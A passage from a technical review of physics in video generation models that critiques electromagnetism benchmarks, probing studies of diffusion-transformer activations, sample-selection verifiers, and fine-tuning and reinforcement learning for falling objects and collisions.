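|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 98.34 | 36.25 | 57.50 | 23.00 | 36.25 | 36.43 |
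| MiniMax H3 | 97.24 | 89.38 | 57.50 | 20.84 | 15.00 | 15.05 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 15.00 | 78.75 | 68.12 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 15.00 | 39.38 | 57.50 | 15.00 | 0.00 | 18.01 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15.00 | 53.75 | 57.50 | 36.25 | 15.00 | 36.32 |
| LingBot-Video | 10.88 | 57.50 | 68.12 | 57.50 | 7.50 | 16.41 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 14.81 | 32.50 | 32.50 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 15.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 15.00 | 10.50 | 15.95 |

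As on the benchmark's other tasks, a score of exactly 15 means the clips were clean but earned no physics points. This happened in 14 of the 48 cases. With full consistency, a score of 36.25 means a physics score of 25 out of 100, and 57.5 means a physics score of 50. On a task that marks each clip right or wrong, these physics scores mean one and two correct clips out of four.

Two identical charged balls on equal strings should move apart and settle symmetrically. Seedance and MiniMax did this almost perfectly, while no other model scored above 15. In some failed clips the balls hardly separated, as if they were uncharged, and in others extra balls appeared.

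The test is weaker than the near-perfect scores suggest. Once the balls have separated and settled on strings of fixed, equal length, the software checks only how symmetrical they are. Identical balls push each other equally hard whatever their charge, so the result would get full marks whether both strings hung at 17° or both at 27°. The test therefore checks the direction of the force but not Coulomb's law. As with the U-shaped tube, a model could also be reproducing a familiar textbook picture.

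This task accounts for the whole lead of the top two models. On the other five tasks, Seedance, MiniMax, Cosmos, Wan and LingBot all average between 38 and 41 points.

In the magnetic braking test, a magnet and a matching nonmagnetic object slide down a copper slope. The magnet induces eddy currents in the copper, and these currents slow the magnet. The software checks whether the magnet arrives later and moves more slowly than the other object, and each check counts for half of the physics score.

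The eight models' average physics score was 53, and a model that picked the slower object at random would score about 50. Unreadable clips count as zero, so the models may do somewhat better than chance when the clip is clear. MiniMax passed seven of its eight checks, but this could be luck. A guessing model has a one in 16 chance of choosing the right object in all four clips, so the chance that at least one of eight guessing models would do so is about 40%.

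When a magnet passes through a coil connected to a lamp that responds to current in either direction, the lamp should flash twice, because the flux rises as the magnet enters and falls as it leaves. Gao and colleagues score only the entry, giving half the physics marks if the magnet enters the coil and the other half if the lamp is lit at that moment.

Four models scored 57.5, the score a model gets if the magnet enters the coil in every clip and the lamp never visibly lights. A model could earn that score by moving an object through a hole. The scores of Cosmos and LingBot are consistent with a lit lamp in one clip out of four, but even that may not show induction, because a lamp that was on before the magnet arrived also passes.

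A dark lamp can also be correct. Suppose the flux through each turn of the coil rises from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁵ webers in a twentieth of a second. A coil with 1,000 turns then produces 0.6 volts on average, too little for a red LED, which needs about 1.8 volts. A coil with 5,000 turns produces 3 volts, which is enough. A viewer probably can't tell from a picture of the apparatus which coil it shows.

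In the jumping-rings test, a closed ring and a slit ring sit on matching apparatus that switches on at the same moment. The closed ring should jump and the slit one should stay down, but a clip gets full marks as long as the slit ring rises no more than 80% as high as the closed one. If both rise equally or the closed ring doesn't rise, the clip scores zero.

Every clip got full marks for visual consistency, but four of the eight models scored zero on physics. LingBot had the highest physics score, 50, which is about what a model would get by always making one ring jump and choosing the ring at random.

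The swinging plates are the clearest failure. A clip passes if the solid plate completes fewer swings than the slotted one, as it should. Only one of the 32 clips passed, and it came from Seedance. If the plate that stopped first had been random, about 16 would have passed. The two plates therefore probably behaved alike in most of the readable clips, as expected if the slots made no difference to the motion.

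The measurement is also strict because it seems to count a swing only while it is larger than about a tenth of the release angle. If the solid plate lost half its swing by the end of the clip and the slotted plate lost none, both would have the same swing count and the clip would fail, even though the solid plate was correctly braked more.

### What a compass should do

The remaining task has a wire between two compasses. Once a current flows, the needles should end up pointing in opposite directions. The field at distance r from a long straight wire with current I has the strength

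B = μ₀I/(2πr)

and circles the wire, so it points in opposite directions on opposite sides. The constant μ₀ is 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. With 5 amperes in a wire 5 centimetres from a compass, B is 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 5/0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ tesla, or 20 microtesla.

That is about as strong as the horizontal part of the Earth's field in central Europe. If the wire is vertical and one compass lies north of it, the wire's field is perpendicular to the Earth's. Two equal fields at right angles add up to a field halfway between them, so the needle turns 45°. A compass the same distance to the south turns 45° the other way, so the needles end up 90° apart.

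The benchmark would give this correct result only half marks for physics. Its physics score is 100·(1 − cos d)/2, where d is the angle between the needles, so an angle of 90° gets a physics score of 50 and a total score of 57.5. The wire in this arrangement would have to carry about 57 amperes to bring the needles 170° apart. The scoring in effect assumes that the wire's field is much stronger than the Earth's.

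This flaw doesn't explain the models' results, which were far below 57.5. MiniMax had a physics score of 0.06, so its needles were practically parallel. Seedance and Wan scored about 25, which would fit needles pointing in opposite directions in one clip out of four. Two compass needles are parallel when there is no current, and probably also in most pictures of two compasses.

### Two other benchmarks

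Chen and colleagues include magnetic and electric interaction among the 25 physical dimensions of *PVBench*. They have no measurement for it, so a vision-language model rates each clip from 1 to 5, checking, for example, whether like poles repel, whether static electricity attracts light objects and whether sparks follow the field lines. Average ratings ranged from 1.10 for Wan 2.1 to 3.29 for Seedance 2.5, both generating video from text alone.

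Adding a first frame raised Wan 2.2's rating from 1.29 to 2.71 but lowered Seedance's from 3.29 to 2.90. An image of the apparatus may help a weaker model draw the right scene, but that would not mean the model gets the forces right.

The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78, but this rests on 15 clips, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. People also can't see a field, so their agreement with the judge shows only that a clip looks right to both, and *PhyGround*'s objection applies to both.

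Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments by Motamed and colleagues, has only two magnetism scenes out of 66. Each was filmed from three angles, giving six test clips per model. A single invented object or camera cut in a generated video could therefore change the result considerably, and the category provides almost no evidence of how models handle magnetic forces in general.

The direct evidence on electromagnetism therefore consists of only 192 clips from the Last Exam, about 20 clips per model configuration in *PVBench*, and two filmed scenes. None of these tests repeats a scene with only the charge or current changed, as the earthquake experiment did with the shaking of the ceiling. The results show that today's video models often fail to show the effect of a slit, a slot or a current, but they aren't enough to rank the models on electromagnetism or to determine which laws, if any,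 a model has learned.

### Gauss's law as a penalty

One way to teach a generator about fields is to train it on pictures of them. *Physics Informed Generative Models for Magnetic Field Images* (Aung, Lum and colleagues, 2025) does this with still images of the magnetic fields of computer chips. A short circuit inside a chip changes the pattern of currents, and a magnetometer that scans the surface can pick up the resulting field. Engineers could train software on these scans to find such faults, but manufacturers rarely share them. The team had only 17 scans, from two real chips and one simulated one, and wanted a diffusion model to produce more.

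They first multiplied the 17 scans by adding noise, rotating them and warping them. They then added two terms to the usual denoising loss:

L = L_MSE + 0.5·|∇·B| + 0.2·|B at the edges|

The first penalty comes from Gauss's law for magnetism, ∇·B = 0. Magnetic field lines never start or end, so the field obeys the same condition as the velocity of an incompressible fluid. The second penalty pushes the field towards zero at the edge of the image, because fields fade with distance from their source.

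Neither penalty quite matches the physics. The team computes the divergence as ∂Bx/∂x + ∂By/∂y, but the law also includes ∂Bz/∂z, the change in the vertical component with height. In a flat slice above a chip, the first two terms should add up to −∂Bz/∂z, which is generally not zero. The scans show Bz, which this penalty leaves out, and the paper does not explain how the team obtains Bx and By from them. The other penalty is inexact because the real field reaches zero only far from the chip, not necessarily at the edge of the picture.

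| Images | Divergence (lower is better) | Accepted by industry experts | Accepted by academic experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.0045 | – | – |
| Diffusion model without penalties | 0.124 | 55% | 0% |
| Diffusion model with penalties | 0.103 | 70% | 65% |
| With penalties, then brighter and more saturated colours | 0.0205 | 80% | 0% |

The penalties lowered the divergence by only 17%, and it remained 23 times as high as in the original scans. Experts accepted more of the images, but each group saw only 20 from each of the first two models. The largest drop in divergence came afterwards, when the team doubled the colour saturation and raised the brightness and contrast by half in an ordinary image-processing program.

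Changing the colours can't make a magnetic field obey the laws of physics any better. One likely reason for the drop in divergence is that strong saturation turns large areas into nearly uniform colour, where the derivatives are close to zero. A blank image would score a perfect 0. The academic experts rejected all 40 of the recoloured images as oversaturated, although these had by far the lowest divergence of any generated images. These numbers hardly support the conclusion of *Aung and colleagues* that their model respects the rules of electromagnetism. The images are also stills, so they provide no evidence about dynamics.

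### When the model receives the field

Other researchers avoid the problem of hidden causes by giving the network the fields. *Accelerated Time-Domain Simulation of Complex Photonic Structures* (2025) trains a neural operator, a network that learns to advance a physical field in time, on simulated light waves hitting small structures. At every step, the network predicts the electric field Ez and the two magnetic components Hx and Hy, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. It runs 11 times as fast as the solver at about 95% accuracy, and it also works for shapes outside its training data.

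A picture of Ez alone can't show which way a pulse is travelling, because pulses moving left and right can have the same electric profile. Their magnetic components differ, which reveals the direction. A network that receives Ez and both magnetic components has the full state of the wave, whereas a video generator has to infer it from a picture of the surroundings.

*From random patterns to nanophotonic structures* (2026) uses even more data, 700,140 simulated field maps from 5,001 random shapes, each with 140 different material values. Its network receives the material at every point and predicts the steady pattern of the wave, so it does not have to predict how events unfold over time. *Universal Physics Simulation* (2025) is closer to generative video models, since it trains a diffusion model on simulated electromagnetic fields. *Diffusion-Based Electromagnetic Inverse Design of Scattering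 Structured Media* (2025) works in the opposite direction, generating a structure that should scatter waves in a desired way.

These systems show that neural networks can learn electromagnetic relationships from simulations when the relevant quantities are in the input, but not that a generator trained on ordinary footage can infer a charge or current that the footage doesn't show. No published study seems to have trained a video generator on simulated charged particles or waves and then changed the hidden cause.

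A beam of electrons in a glass tube would suit such a test, because a little gas in the tube makes the beam glow. Electrons moving at 10,000 kilometres per second through a magnetic field of 1 millitesla follow a circle about 5.7 centimetres in radius. Doubling the field should halve the radius, and reversing it should bend the beam the other way. Researchers could state the field in the prompt, or leave it out and show the model the first part of the curve, which would be enough to predict the rest.

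## Do models hold physical knowledge that their videos fail to show?

In the earthquake experiment, some models froze the lamp in mid-air when given a single frame, although they had learned how it moves. A bad video is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks physical knowledge. Several teams have instead looked for that knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model denoises a clip.

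### Reading a quantity from activations

Each block of a diffusion transformer outputs a list of numbers for every patch of the video (1,536 of them in the smallest Wan model). A probe is a small model that learns to predict a physical quantity from these numbers. The most common kind is linear:

q̂ = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, q̂ is the predicted quantity, and w and b are weights that researchers fit on videos where they know the true value, such as a ball's speed in a simulator. They test the probe on other videos. For a continuous quantity, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that only matches always guessing the average, and negative for a probe that does worse. For a yes/no question, the usual score is accuracy or AUC, where AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing gives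 0.5 on both.

The main pitfall is that a probe can read a quantity that the model never uses. A ball's position, for example, is already in the latent that enters the network, so almost any network that passes its input along will contain it. Four controls help:

- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers attach the true values to the wrong videos and fit the probe again. With 1,536 numbers per video and only a few hundred training videos, a linear probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so its score on new videos has to fall to chance.
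- **Random weights.** An untrained copy of the network shows how much a probe can get from the input and the layout of the patches alone.
- **The input.** The same probe on the noisy latent shows what was readable before the network did anything.
- **Removal.** Researchers delete the directions in the activations that carry the quantity and check whether the model's output gets worse than after deleting other directions.

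Only removal and steering test whether the model uses the information. Steering means pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the video changes.

### Running the generator backwards

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* has the subtitle "When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show". Its team probed Wan 1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B on real videos, and so had to work out which noise each model would have turned into a given video. A sampling step of size Δ has the form

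x(s + Δ) = x(s) + Δ·u(x(s), s)

Reversing a step exactly requires the predicted direction u at the earlier point, which is unknown. The team used the direction at the later point instead:

x(s) ≈ x(s + Δ) − Δ·u(x(s + Δ), s + Δ)

With 100 steps, sampling forward again from the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only minor artefacts.

The videos came from IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks that pair possible events with impossible ones. In the impossible events, an object might vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, pass through another object or hang without support. The probes were trained on 60% of the clips and judged the rest one at a time. Probes on Wan halfway through denoising were right on 81.27% of clips, averaged over its blocks and both benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta that learns by prediction and does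 not generate clips. Wan's best block reached 88.90%. The same probe scored 50% on the VAE latents before the transformer had processed them.

The probes also recovered the starting position and speed of a simulated ball on a parabolic path. R² was at least 0.99 for both quantities in all three models, except for speed in Wan, where it was 0.88. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, every model scored only about 55% to 68%.

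The team did not ask the three models to generate the test events, so the evidence that their outputs break the same laws comes from other studies. In *LikePhys*, Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) and CogVideoX (2 billion) denoised the possible video more accurately in only about 52% of pairs. *LikePhys* used different videos, so the gap to 81% is not exact, but the comparison suggests that a network can contain a clear signal of plausibility that hardly affects how well it denoises.

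The team also tested which blocks matter most by adding noise to one block at a time during generation, inverting the resulting video and scoring it with the probe. In Wan, noise in the first nine of 30 blocks did the most harm, although the probes detected plausibility best at about block 22. The team concludes that the network establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes easiest to detect later. That is plausible, but noise in an early block passes through all the later ones and would probably damage most aspects of a video, including those unrelated to physics.

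### Was the signal already in the input?

The team's strongest claim is that the transformer constructs the signal, because a linear probe on the VAE latent does no better than chance. But the inversion computes every activation from that latent and the prompt, so the activations cannot contain information about the video that the latent lacks. The probe result shows only that the information cannot be decoded linearly from the latent.

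Ghorbani (2026) probed the latents of Wan 2.1 in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. The study divided the picture into a 4×4 grid and measured the size of the change in each cell's latent from one frame to the next, ignoring its sign. A linear probe on these sizes picked the possible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs, or 80% when it also received the latent values themselves. With signed changes it scored 52%. The sign probably matters because a vanishing object makes its part of the picture darker if the wall behind it is darker than the object, and brighter if the wall is brighter. A linear probe can't treat these opposite changes as the same event, but their sizes are similar.

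The transformer still matters. When Ghorbani's probe classified clips one at a time, it was right on only 62%, far below the 81% for Wan's activations (though that average includes InfLevel), so the network makes plausibility much easier to detect. But the result does suggest that part of the signal is sensitivity to abrupt change, which helps in spotting a vanished ball but is not the same as knowing a law of motion.

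Ghorbani's main experiment tests whether models "know more than they show", using models that generate human movement as a set of moving joints instead of as video, which lets him calculate the physics of each motion exactly. At every denoising step, these models also estimate the finished motion, and this estimate is what the model "shows" at that point. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the layers of one of them, MDM, predicted how well balanced the final body would be with an R² of 0.838. Calculating balance directly from the estimate gave an R² of 0.783, and this gap looks like hidden knowledge.

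But this compares a trained probe with an untrained formula. When Ghorbani tuned equally flexible probes for both, the estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and adding the layer to the estimate brought no gain. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where adding the layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43, though this gain shrank to less than 0.02 by 60% of denoising.

These models are small and don't generate images, so the result may not carry over to video generators. But it sets a fair standard, and according to Ghorbani, no earlier probing study compared a model's activations with an equally well-tuned reading of the model's own estimate.

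### Position, contact and velocity

Jain and Wu probed the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 with simulated scenes from RigidBench. They added noise to 5,000 clips, ran them through the network and averaged the activations over the patches that each object covers. They fitted a separate probe for each of 30 blocks and five noise levels.

| Linear probe | Trained Wan | Random weights | Trained Wan, shuffled labels |
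|---|---|---|---|
| Position (R²) | 0.709 | 0.388 | −0.006 |
| Contact with another object or surface (AUC) | 0.799 | 0.696 | 0.506 |

Probes could read position and contact from the first block. The random network also did fairly well. Its position score rose to 0.769 when the probe was a small neural network, against 0.878 for the trained Wan. Much of the information about position is therefore in the input and the arrangement of the patches.

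The probe may also be using a shortcut to score well on position. It predicts coordinates in the simulated room, and tables and floors lie at different coordinates in different rooms. A probe that recognised the kitchen could predict roughly where the table is without locating the apple that falls onto it.

The probes recovered velocity and rotation poorly. Even the neural-network probe averaged −0.01 for velocity, with a best single result of 0.278. The average was 0.035 for orientation and about zero for the rate of rotation.

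To find out whether Wan uses position, Jain and Wu fitted a probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until position was no longer readable. This took about 34 of the 3,072 dimensions on average. They then compared the effect on the flow-matching loss with two controls:

| Removed from the activations | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Position directions | 0.602 |
| High-variance directions, matched for the amount of variation removed | 0.023 |
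| Random directions, matched in number | 0.012 |

The position directions clearly matter to the model, but probably not only for the positions of objects. The training target is a clip's latent minus noise, so if both have a variance of about 1, a network that always output zero would have a loss of about 2. If the objects cover 2% of the frame, outputting zero for them alone would raise the average loss by only about 0.04. The loss rose by 0.602, which means that the whole picture deteriorated. The team removed the directions from every patch, including the background, so these directions may well help the network track where things are in general.

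The weak velocity result conflicts with the findings of Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* They probed Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 on 200 simulated videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight. When the input was equal parts video and noise, probes on Wan's activations in the patches around the ball reached an R² of 0.98 for rolling speed and 0.92 for gravity. The same probes on the model's input reached about 0.84 for speed and 0.27 for gravity. With shuffled labels, the average R² was −0.056.

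Differences in models and scenes probably explain part of the conflict. A ball rolling steadily under an overhead camera is a much easier case than everyday objects in furnished rooms, seen from many angles and at rest for most of the clip. The probes also differ. Jain and Wu's linear probes averaged −14.96 for velocity, whereas always predicting the average would have scored about 0, so some of the weakness must come from badly fitted probes. Kneifl and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and is less prone to poor fits of this kind.

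Their probes for Wan and CogVideoX also worked on scenes they had not been fitted to. The team replaced the ball with a soda can, changed the floor or the camera angle, or added more balls. After the team rescaled each probe's output on ten videos of the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

They then steered the models by pushing the activations towards "right" during the noisiest part of sampling, using random seeds for which the ball would otherwise roll left. In all three models, this reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion did. The prompt worked for 30% of seeds with Wan and for 4% or fewer with the other two. Pushing towards "left" did not reverse the ball for any seed. This is good evidence that the models use this information about direction when they generate a video.

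### What encoders can and cannot tell us

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how a video network organises physical information, but it covers encoders, which turn a finished clip into a list of numbers that other software can use. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in their pixels. Neither generates a video from noise, so these results cannot explain why a generated ball falls too slowly. Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models may be organised differently.

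Probes for separating possible from impossible IntPhys events score near 50% in V-JEPA 2's early layers, then jump to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. They do best in the middle third and get worse towards the output.

This jump weakens the main comparison in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, which averages accuracy over all blocks. If a third of an encoder's blocks score 50% and the rest 85%, the average is 73%, close to the 71.36% reported for V-JEPA 2. So part of the generators' lead may come from the signal appearing earlier in the network rather than from a better signal.

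Probes could read speed and acceleration from the early layers, but the direction of motion only from the jump onwards. The direction of motion was also spread over many dimensions of the representation. Joseph and colleagues had to remove 40 to 50 of them before a probe could no longer read it, compared with about 20 for possible versus impossible events. When they tried to change the encoded direction of motion by pushing along a single probe dimension, the result was still more than 80° off target. Pushing along all the probe dimensions brought the error below 0.5°. Similarly, in generators, steering the rolling ball took a separate vector for every patch.

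The encoders don't seem to store an object's velocity as two or three numbers and use them in every calculation, as a physics engine does. The directions in their representations that encode motion overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events no more than random directions would. But encoding motion and detecting impossible events do depend on a shared computation. Blocking attention between neighbouring patches around the jump reduced R² for direction of motion from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at classifying photographs barely changed.

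Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lack compact, reusable variables like those of a physics engine, and their data support that. It is weaker evidence against learned dynamics, because a network could store velocity redundantly across 50 dimensions and still update it by the right rule.

### Unexpressed knowledge or correlates of motion?

The experiments could mean that generators encode physical laws that their videos fail to show, or that the probes pick up features that merely correlate with correct motion. The probing results mostly support a position between the two. Generators represent parts of the physical state, and they use their representation of direction, but representing a state doesn't require representing the law that governs how it changes. A network can represent that a ball is moving at 10 centimetres per second and still make it stop for no reason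 in the next frame. Kneifl and colleagues say that their probes do not test whether the law that relates the states holds.

In the gravity experiment, simulated gravity ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of the Earth's, so that the ball would not land during the clip. A probe that recovers such a value has measured how strongly a path curves, which does not show that the model expects a dropped ball to accelerate at 9.81 m/s².

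More importantly, the videos in these tests already contained the motion. Even at the highest noise level, the input was 99% noise and 1% simulated video. Speed was still readable there, and since the clean first frame that the model also received does not show speed, the network must have extracted it from that 1%. When the same network generates a clip, it starts from pure noise and has to choose a motion. A network that recognises motion well may still choose badly, which would explain both the high probe scores and the slow falls without assuming hidden knowledge of a physical law.

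Some of the plausibility signal probably comes from features that merely correlate with plausibility. Many impossible events in IntPhys involve a sudden break, and the size of frame-to-frame changes alone is enough to identify most of them. The drop on IntPhys 2 would also be expected if the probes relied partly on cues that are clearer in simple scenes.

A more direct test would change a state inside the network and check the effects. If researchers raised a ball's encoded speed just before a collision, a model that had learned the dynamics should also make the struck ball leave faster. So far, steering has worked only for left and right. The frozen lamp is still the clearest case of a model learning a law but not showing it in its videos.

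### Can the signal pick better samples?

Whatever the probes detect would be useful if it could identify bad clips before the model finishes them. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) tested this, first by running videos that people had rated for physical common sense through CogVideoX-2B. A linear probe on a middle layer reached an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.537 for the noisy latent. Because the videos came from several generators, the probe could have relied on differences in style, so the team repeated the test within each generator and got AUCs between 0.534 and 0.712. A measure of general video quality alone reached 0.555. The signal is therefore real but modest, and a larger trained "verifier" raised the AUC only to 0.68.

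Their selection method starts four clips from different noise. The verifier scores the clips at two points during denoising, and the method drops the lower-scoring half each time. With CogVideoX-2B, the method scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, the benchmark from *Towards World Simulator*. This matched the score from finishing all four clips and keeping the best, and took 37% less time.

The fair estimate of the gain from the physics signal is only 0.025, because using the signal to drop clips scored 0.515 and dropping them at random scored 0.490. Tang and colleagues instead compare 0.515 with a published score of 0.370 for the base model, and attribute most of the improvement to starting several clips. This cannot be right, because picking one of four clips at random is, on average, the same as generating one. The published score probably came from a different test set-up.

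They also tried guidance, which calculates how the verifier's score changes with the noisy latent and adjusts the latent during sampling to raise that score. Guidance and selection together raised CogVideoX-5B's score from 0.363 to 0.496, but selection alone reached only 0.365. The image-to-video version improved only from 24.2 to 26.2 on 42 of the 66 Physics-IQ scenarios. For Wan 2.1 14B, selection alone raised the PhyGenBench score from 0.569 to 0.612, and selection with guidance gave 0.606. When a vision-language model compared the guided Wan clips with the originals, the result was a tie for 157 of 160 prompts.

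In Ghorbani's motion models, when the estimate showed a body floating above the ground a fifth of the way through denoising, the finished motion also floated in about 80% of cases. Stopping those samples early reduced computation by less than a tenth compared with finishing every sample and discarding the bad ones. Even a perfect detector would have reduced it by at most 23%, because only 9% to 18% of samples floated.

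## Does fine-tuning teach a law or correct one kind of scene?

Probes look for knowledge in an unchanged network, whereas fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small, specialised set of clips. If a generator already has part of a law, a few correct examples should bring it out and also improve scenes unlike those in the examples. If it has only a stock of familiar motions, the examples should mostly fix similar scenes.

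### A hundred falling balls

Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a LoRA, which they call a gravity adapter, for Wan 5B, the model whose balls fell at 1.81 m/s². They trained it on 100 simulated clips of one sports ball falling under Earth's gravity, which took about six hours on two GPUs. On new backgrounds, the average effective gravity rose to 6.43 m/s², with a range of 1.24 to 16.64. An adapter for Wan 14B raised that model's average from 2.18 to 5.51.

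At 6.43 m/s², a 2-metre drop still takes 0.79 seconds instead of 0.64. The average is also weak evidence that fall time depends on height. If every ball landed after 0.84 seconds, whatever its height, the average acceleration over drops of 0.5 to 4 metres would also be about 6.4 m/s².

The two-ball drops count against that explanation. If balls dropped from 1 and 2 metres both landed after 0.84 seconds, the upper one would cover its first metre about six frames sooner than the lower one. With the adapter, the upper ball was only 0.95 frames early on average, compared with 4.22 before. Faster playback cannot explain this either. The lags originally ranged from −35 to 30 frames. Speeding up the original falls enough to reach 6.43 m/s² would narrow that range to about −19 to 16, but the measured range with the adapter was −8 to 4. The adapter therefore made the two falls more consistent with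 each other, although no training clip had two balls.

The model does transfer what it learned, but to a scene close to its training clips. Both balls start from heights that the clips covered, so the model could treat the scene as two familiar single falls. Kang and colleagues found the same kind of recombination in their simulated scenes.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also generated 12 clips of cubes on frictionless slopes and concluded from the cubes' motion that the adapter had learned a general principle. The correct acceleration, g·sin θ, nearly doubles from 4.9 m/s² at 30° to 9.5 m/s² at 75°. A model that had only learned to move things downwards faster would look better at every angle, so reproducing that ratio would be stronger evidence of a general principle than more realistic motion.

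The team also left bouncing out of the training clips, so every ball wrongly stops the moment it lands. The adapter could have improved the fall while making the landing worse.

### Five thousand simulated drops

The gravity adapter reduced the error in the object's path from 0.148 to 0.127 on 361 recordings of real objects falling onto cluttered surfaces. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) made the recordings for *PISA Experiments* by hanging each object from an invisible wire and releasing it. They used the recordings to test a larger fine-tuning project based on Open-Sora, an open video model.

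The training clips show one to six household objects falling onto the ground or a small pile. Fine-tuning Open-Sora on 5,000 of these clips, with the flow-matching objective unchanged, reduced its path error on the real recordings from 0.175 to 0.076. CogVideoX-5B, the best of eight unmodified models, had an error of 0.138. Larger training sets of up to 20,000 clips did not help further.

The amount and variety of data seem to matter more here than the number of weights trained. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned all of Wan 5B on their 100 clips, with an added reward stage, they reached 0.123, hardly better than the adapter. The comparison with Open-Sora is rough because the starting models differ.

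Li and colleagues also ran the control needed to test the argument from few examples. They trained on the same 5,000 clips with the pretrained VAE, but started the denoising network from random weights. The result was clearly worse, so pretraining contributes something, though not necessarily knowledge of gravity. It may help mainly with unfamiliar pictures, as it did in the earthquake experiment.

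The fine-tuned Open-Sora did worse outside its training range. Li and colleagues treated heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres and distances of 1 to 3 metres from the camera as familiar, then tested drops from up to 2.5 metres at distances of up to 5 metres. The overlap between the generated and true outlines fell from 0.155 to 0.049, and the average error in landing time rose from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds. Even the smaller error is large, because a model that made every object land after 0.45 seconds would be off by only about 0.06 seconds on average over the familiar heights. Some of the error may come from the measurement, which counts an object as landed when it first moves upward.

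A single picture also doesn't determine the fall time, because it doesn't fix the scale of the scene. A model should therefore produce a spread of fall times that matches the distances in the training data. Li and colleagues built a training set with a wide spread, calculated the correct distribution, and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. Each fall they reconstructed in 3D fitted some possible height and distance, but the distribution of fall times was significantly wrong for all 50 pictures. An ideal flow-matching model would have reproduced the correct distribution. The fine-tuned model had learned to produce plausible falls, but not in the right proportions.

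### New scenes, same five tasks

Jain and Wu tested transfer more systematically. They fine-tuned Wan 2.2 5B on 5,000 simulated clips of RigidBench's five tasks, holding out four scenes and eight objects. Updating nearly all the network's weights reduced the 3D trajectory error by about a fifth, from 2.64 to 2.11. SSIM, which measures frame similarity, barely reflected the improvement, rising from 0.925 to 0.927.

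| Test clips | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and objects | 2.64 | 1.95 | 26% |
| New scenes | 2.31 | 1.99 | 14% |
| New objects | 3.63 | 3.03 | 17% |
| New scenes and new objects | 1.98 | 1.48 | 25% |

With 25 clips per row, the differences between the reductions could easily be chance. The gain clearly did not depend on recognising a particular kitchen or apple. But the new scenes and objects mostly change appearance. Every test clip shows one of the five trained events, with drops from the same range of heights, so the experiment gives little evidence about new kinds of motion.

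Jain and Wu chose the reported version of the model by its score on the same 100 test clips, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. They also trained a LoRA, which reached 2.31 after 1,000 steps and then rose back to 2.59 by step 3,000. If the LoRA were steadily learning a law, its score should not reverse like this, so the later training probably fit details of the particular clips.

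Linear probes of the network's internal activations also recovered an object's position and contacts more accurately after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning improved the model's tracking of the scene and not just the final picture.

### Rewarding the measured path

Flow matching gives a small ball little weight in the training loss. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates complete clips, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring clips more likely.

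Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, applied this to collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling. They first used about 10 million clips to adapt Wan 2.2 5B to continue a video from five frames. They then ran 250 steps of reinforcement learning on about 650 recordings in which they had marked the moving objects by hand.

For each opening, the model generates 20 continuations. Tracking software finds the object's outline in every frame and takes the average position of its pixels as the centre p̂ₜ. If pₜ is the centre in the real recording, the reward is

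R = −average of wₜ·‖pₜ − p̂ₜ‖

A jump in the object's acceleration indicates a collision. The weight wₜ is 3 in the frame where the jump occurs, 2 in the frames next to it, and 1 elsewhere. Training favours continuations that score above the average of their group of 20. If a group's average offset is above 8, its continuations are probably all too poor to learn from, so the team adds the ordinary flow-matching loss on the real clip.

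The average offset fell from 162.78 for the original Wan to 15.03. Most of that drop comes from the input, since the original model saw only one frame. The offset was already 46.27 after fine-tuning on five-frame openings, so reinforcement learning removed an estimated two thirds of the remaining error. That is a large gain, but the test uses only about 50 videos and the same kind of measurement as the reward.

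### Satisfying the measurement alone

A model can increase its reward without getting the physics right. When Zhang and colleagues used the offset without the collision weights, training shifted the model toward simple straight motion and away from complex collisions.

Suppose a ball moving at 10 pixels per frame hits a stationary ball of equal mass five frames before the end of a 49-frame clip. The first ball should stop and the second should leave at the same speed. If the generated first ball instead passes through while the second stays put, each is wrong by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pixels in the last five frames. The average error over the clip is only about 3 pixels, or about 4 with the collision weights.

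The weights also hardly changed the published scores. The average offset was 15.41 with equal weights and 15.03 with the chosen ones, and the overlap was 0.64 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues show the improvement in sample videos, which suggests that the metric is not very sensitive to collisions.

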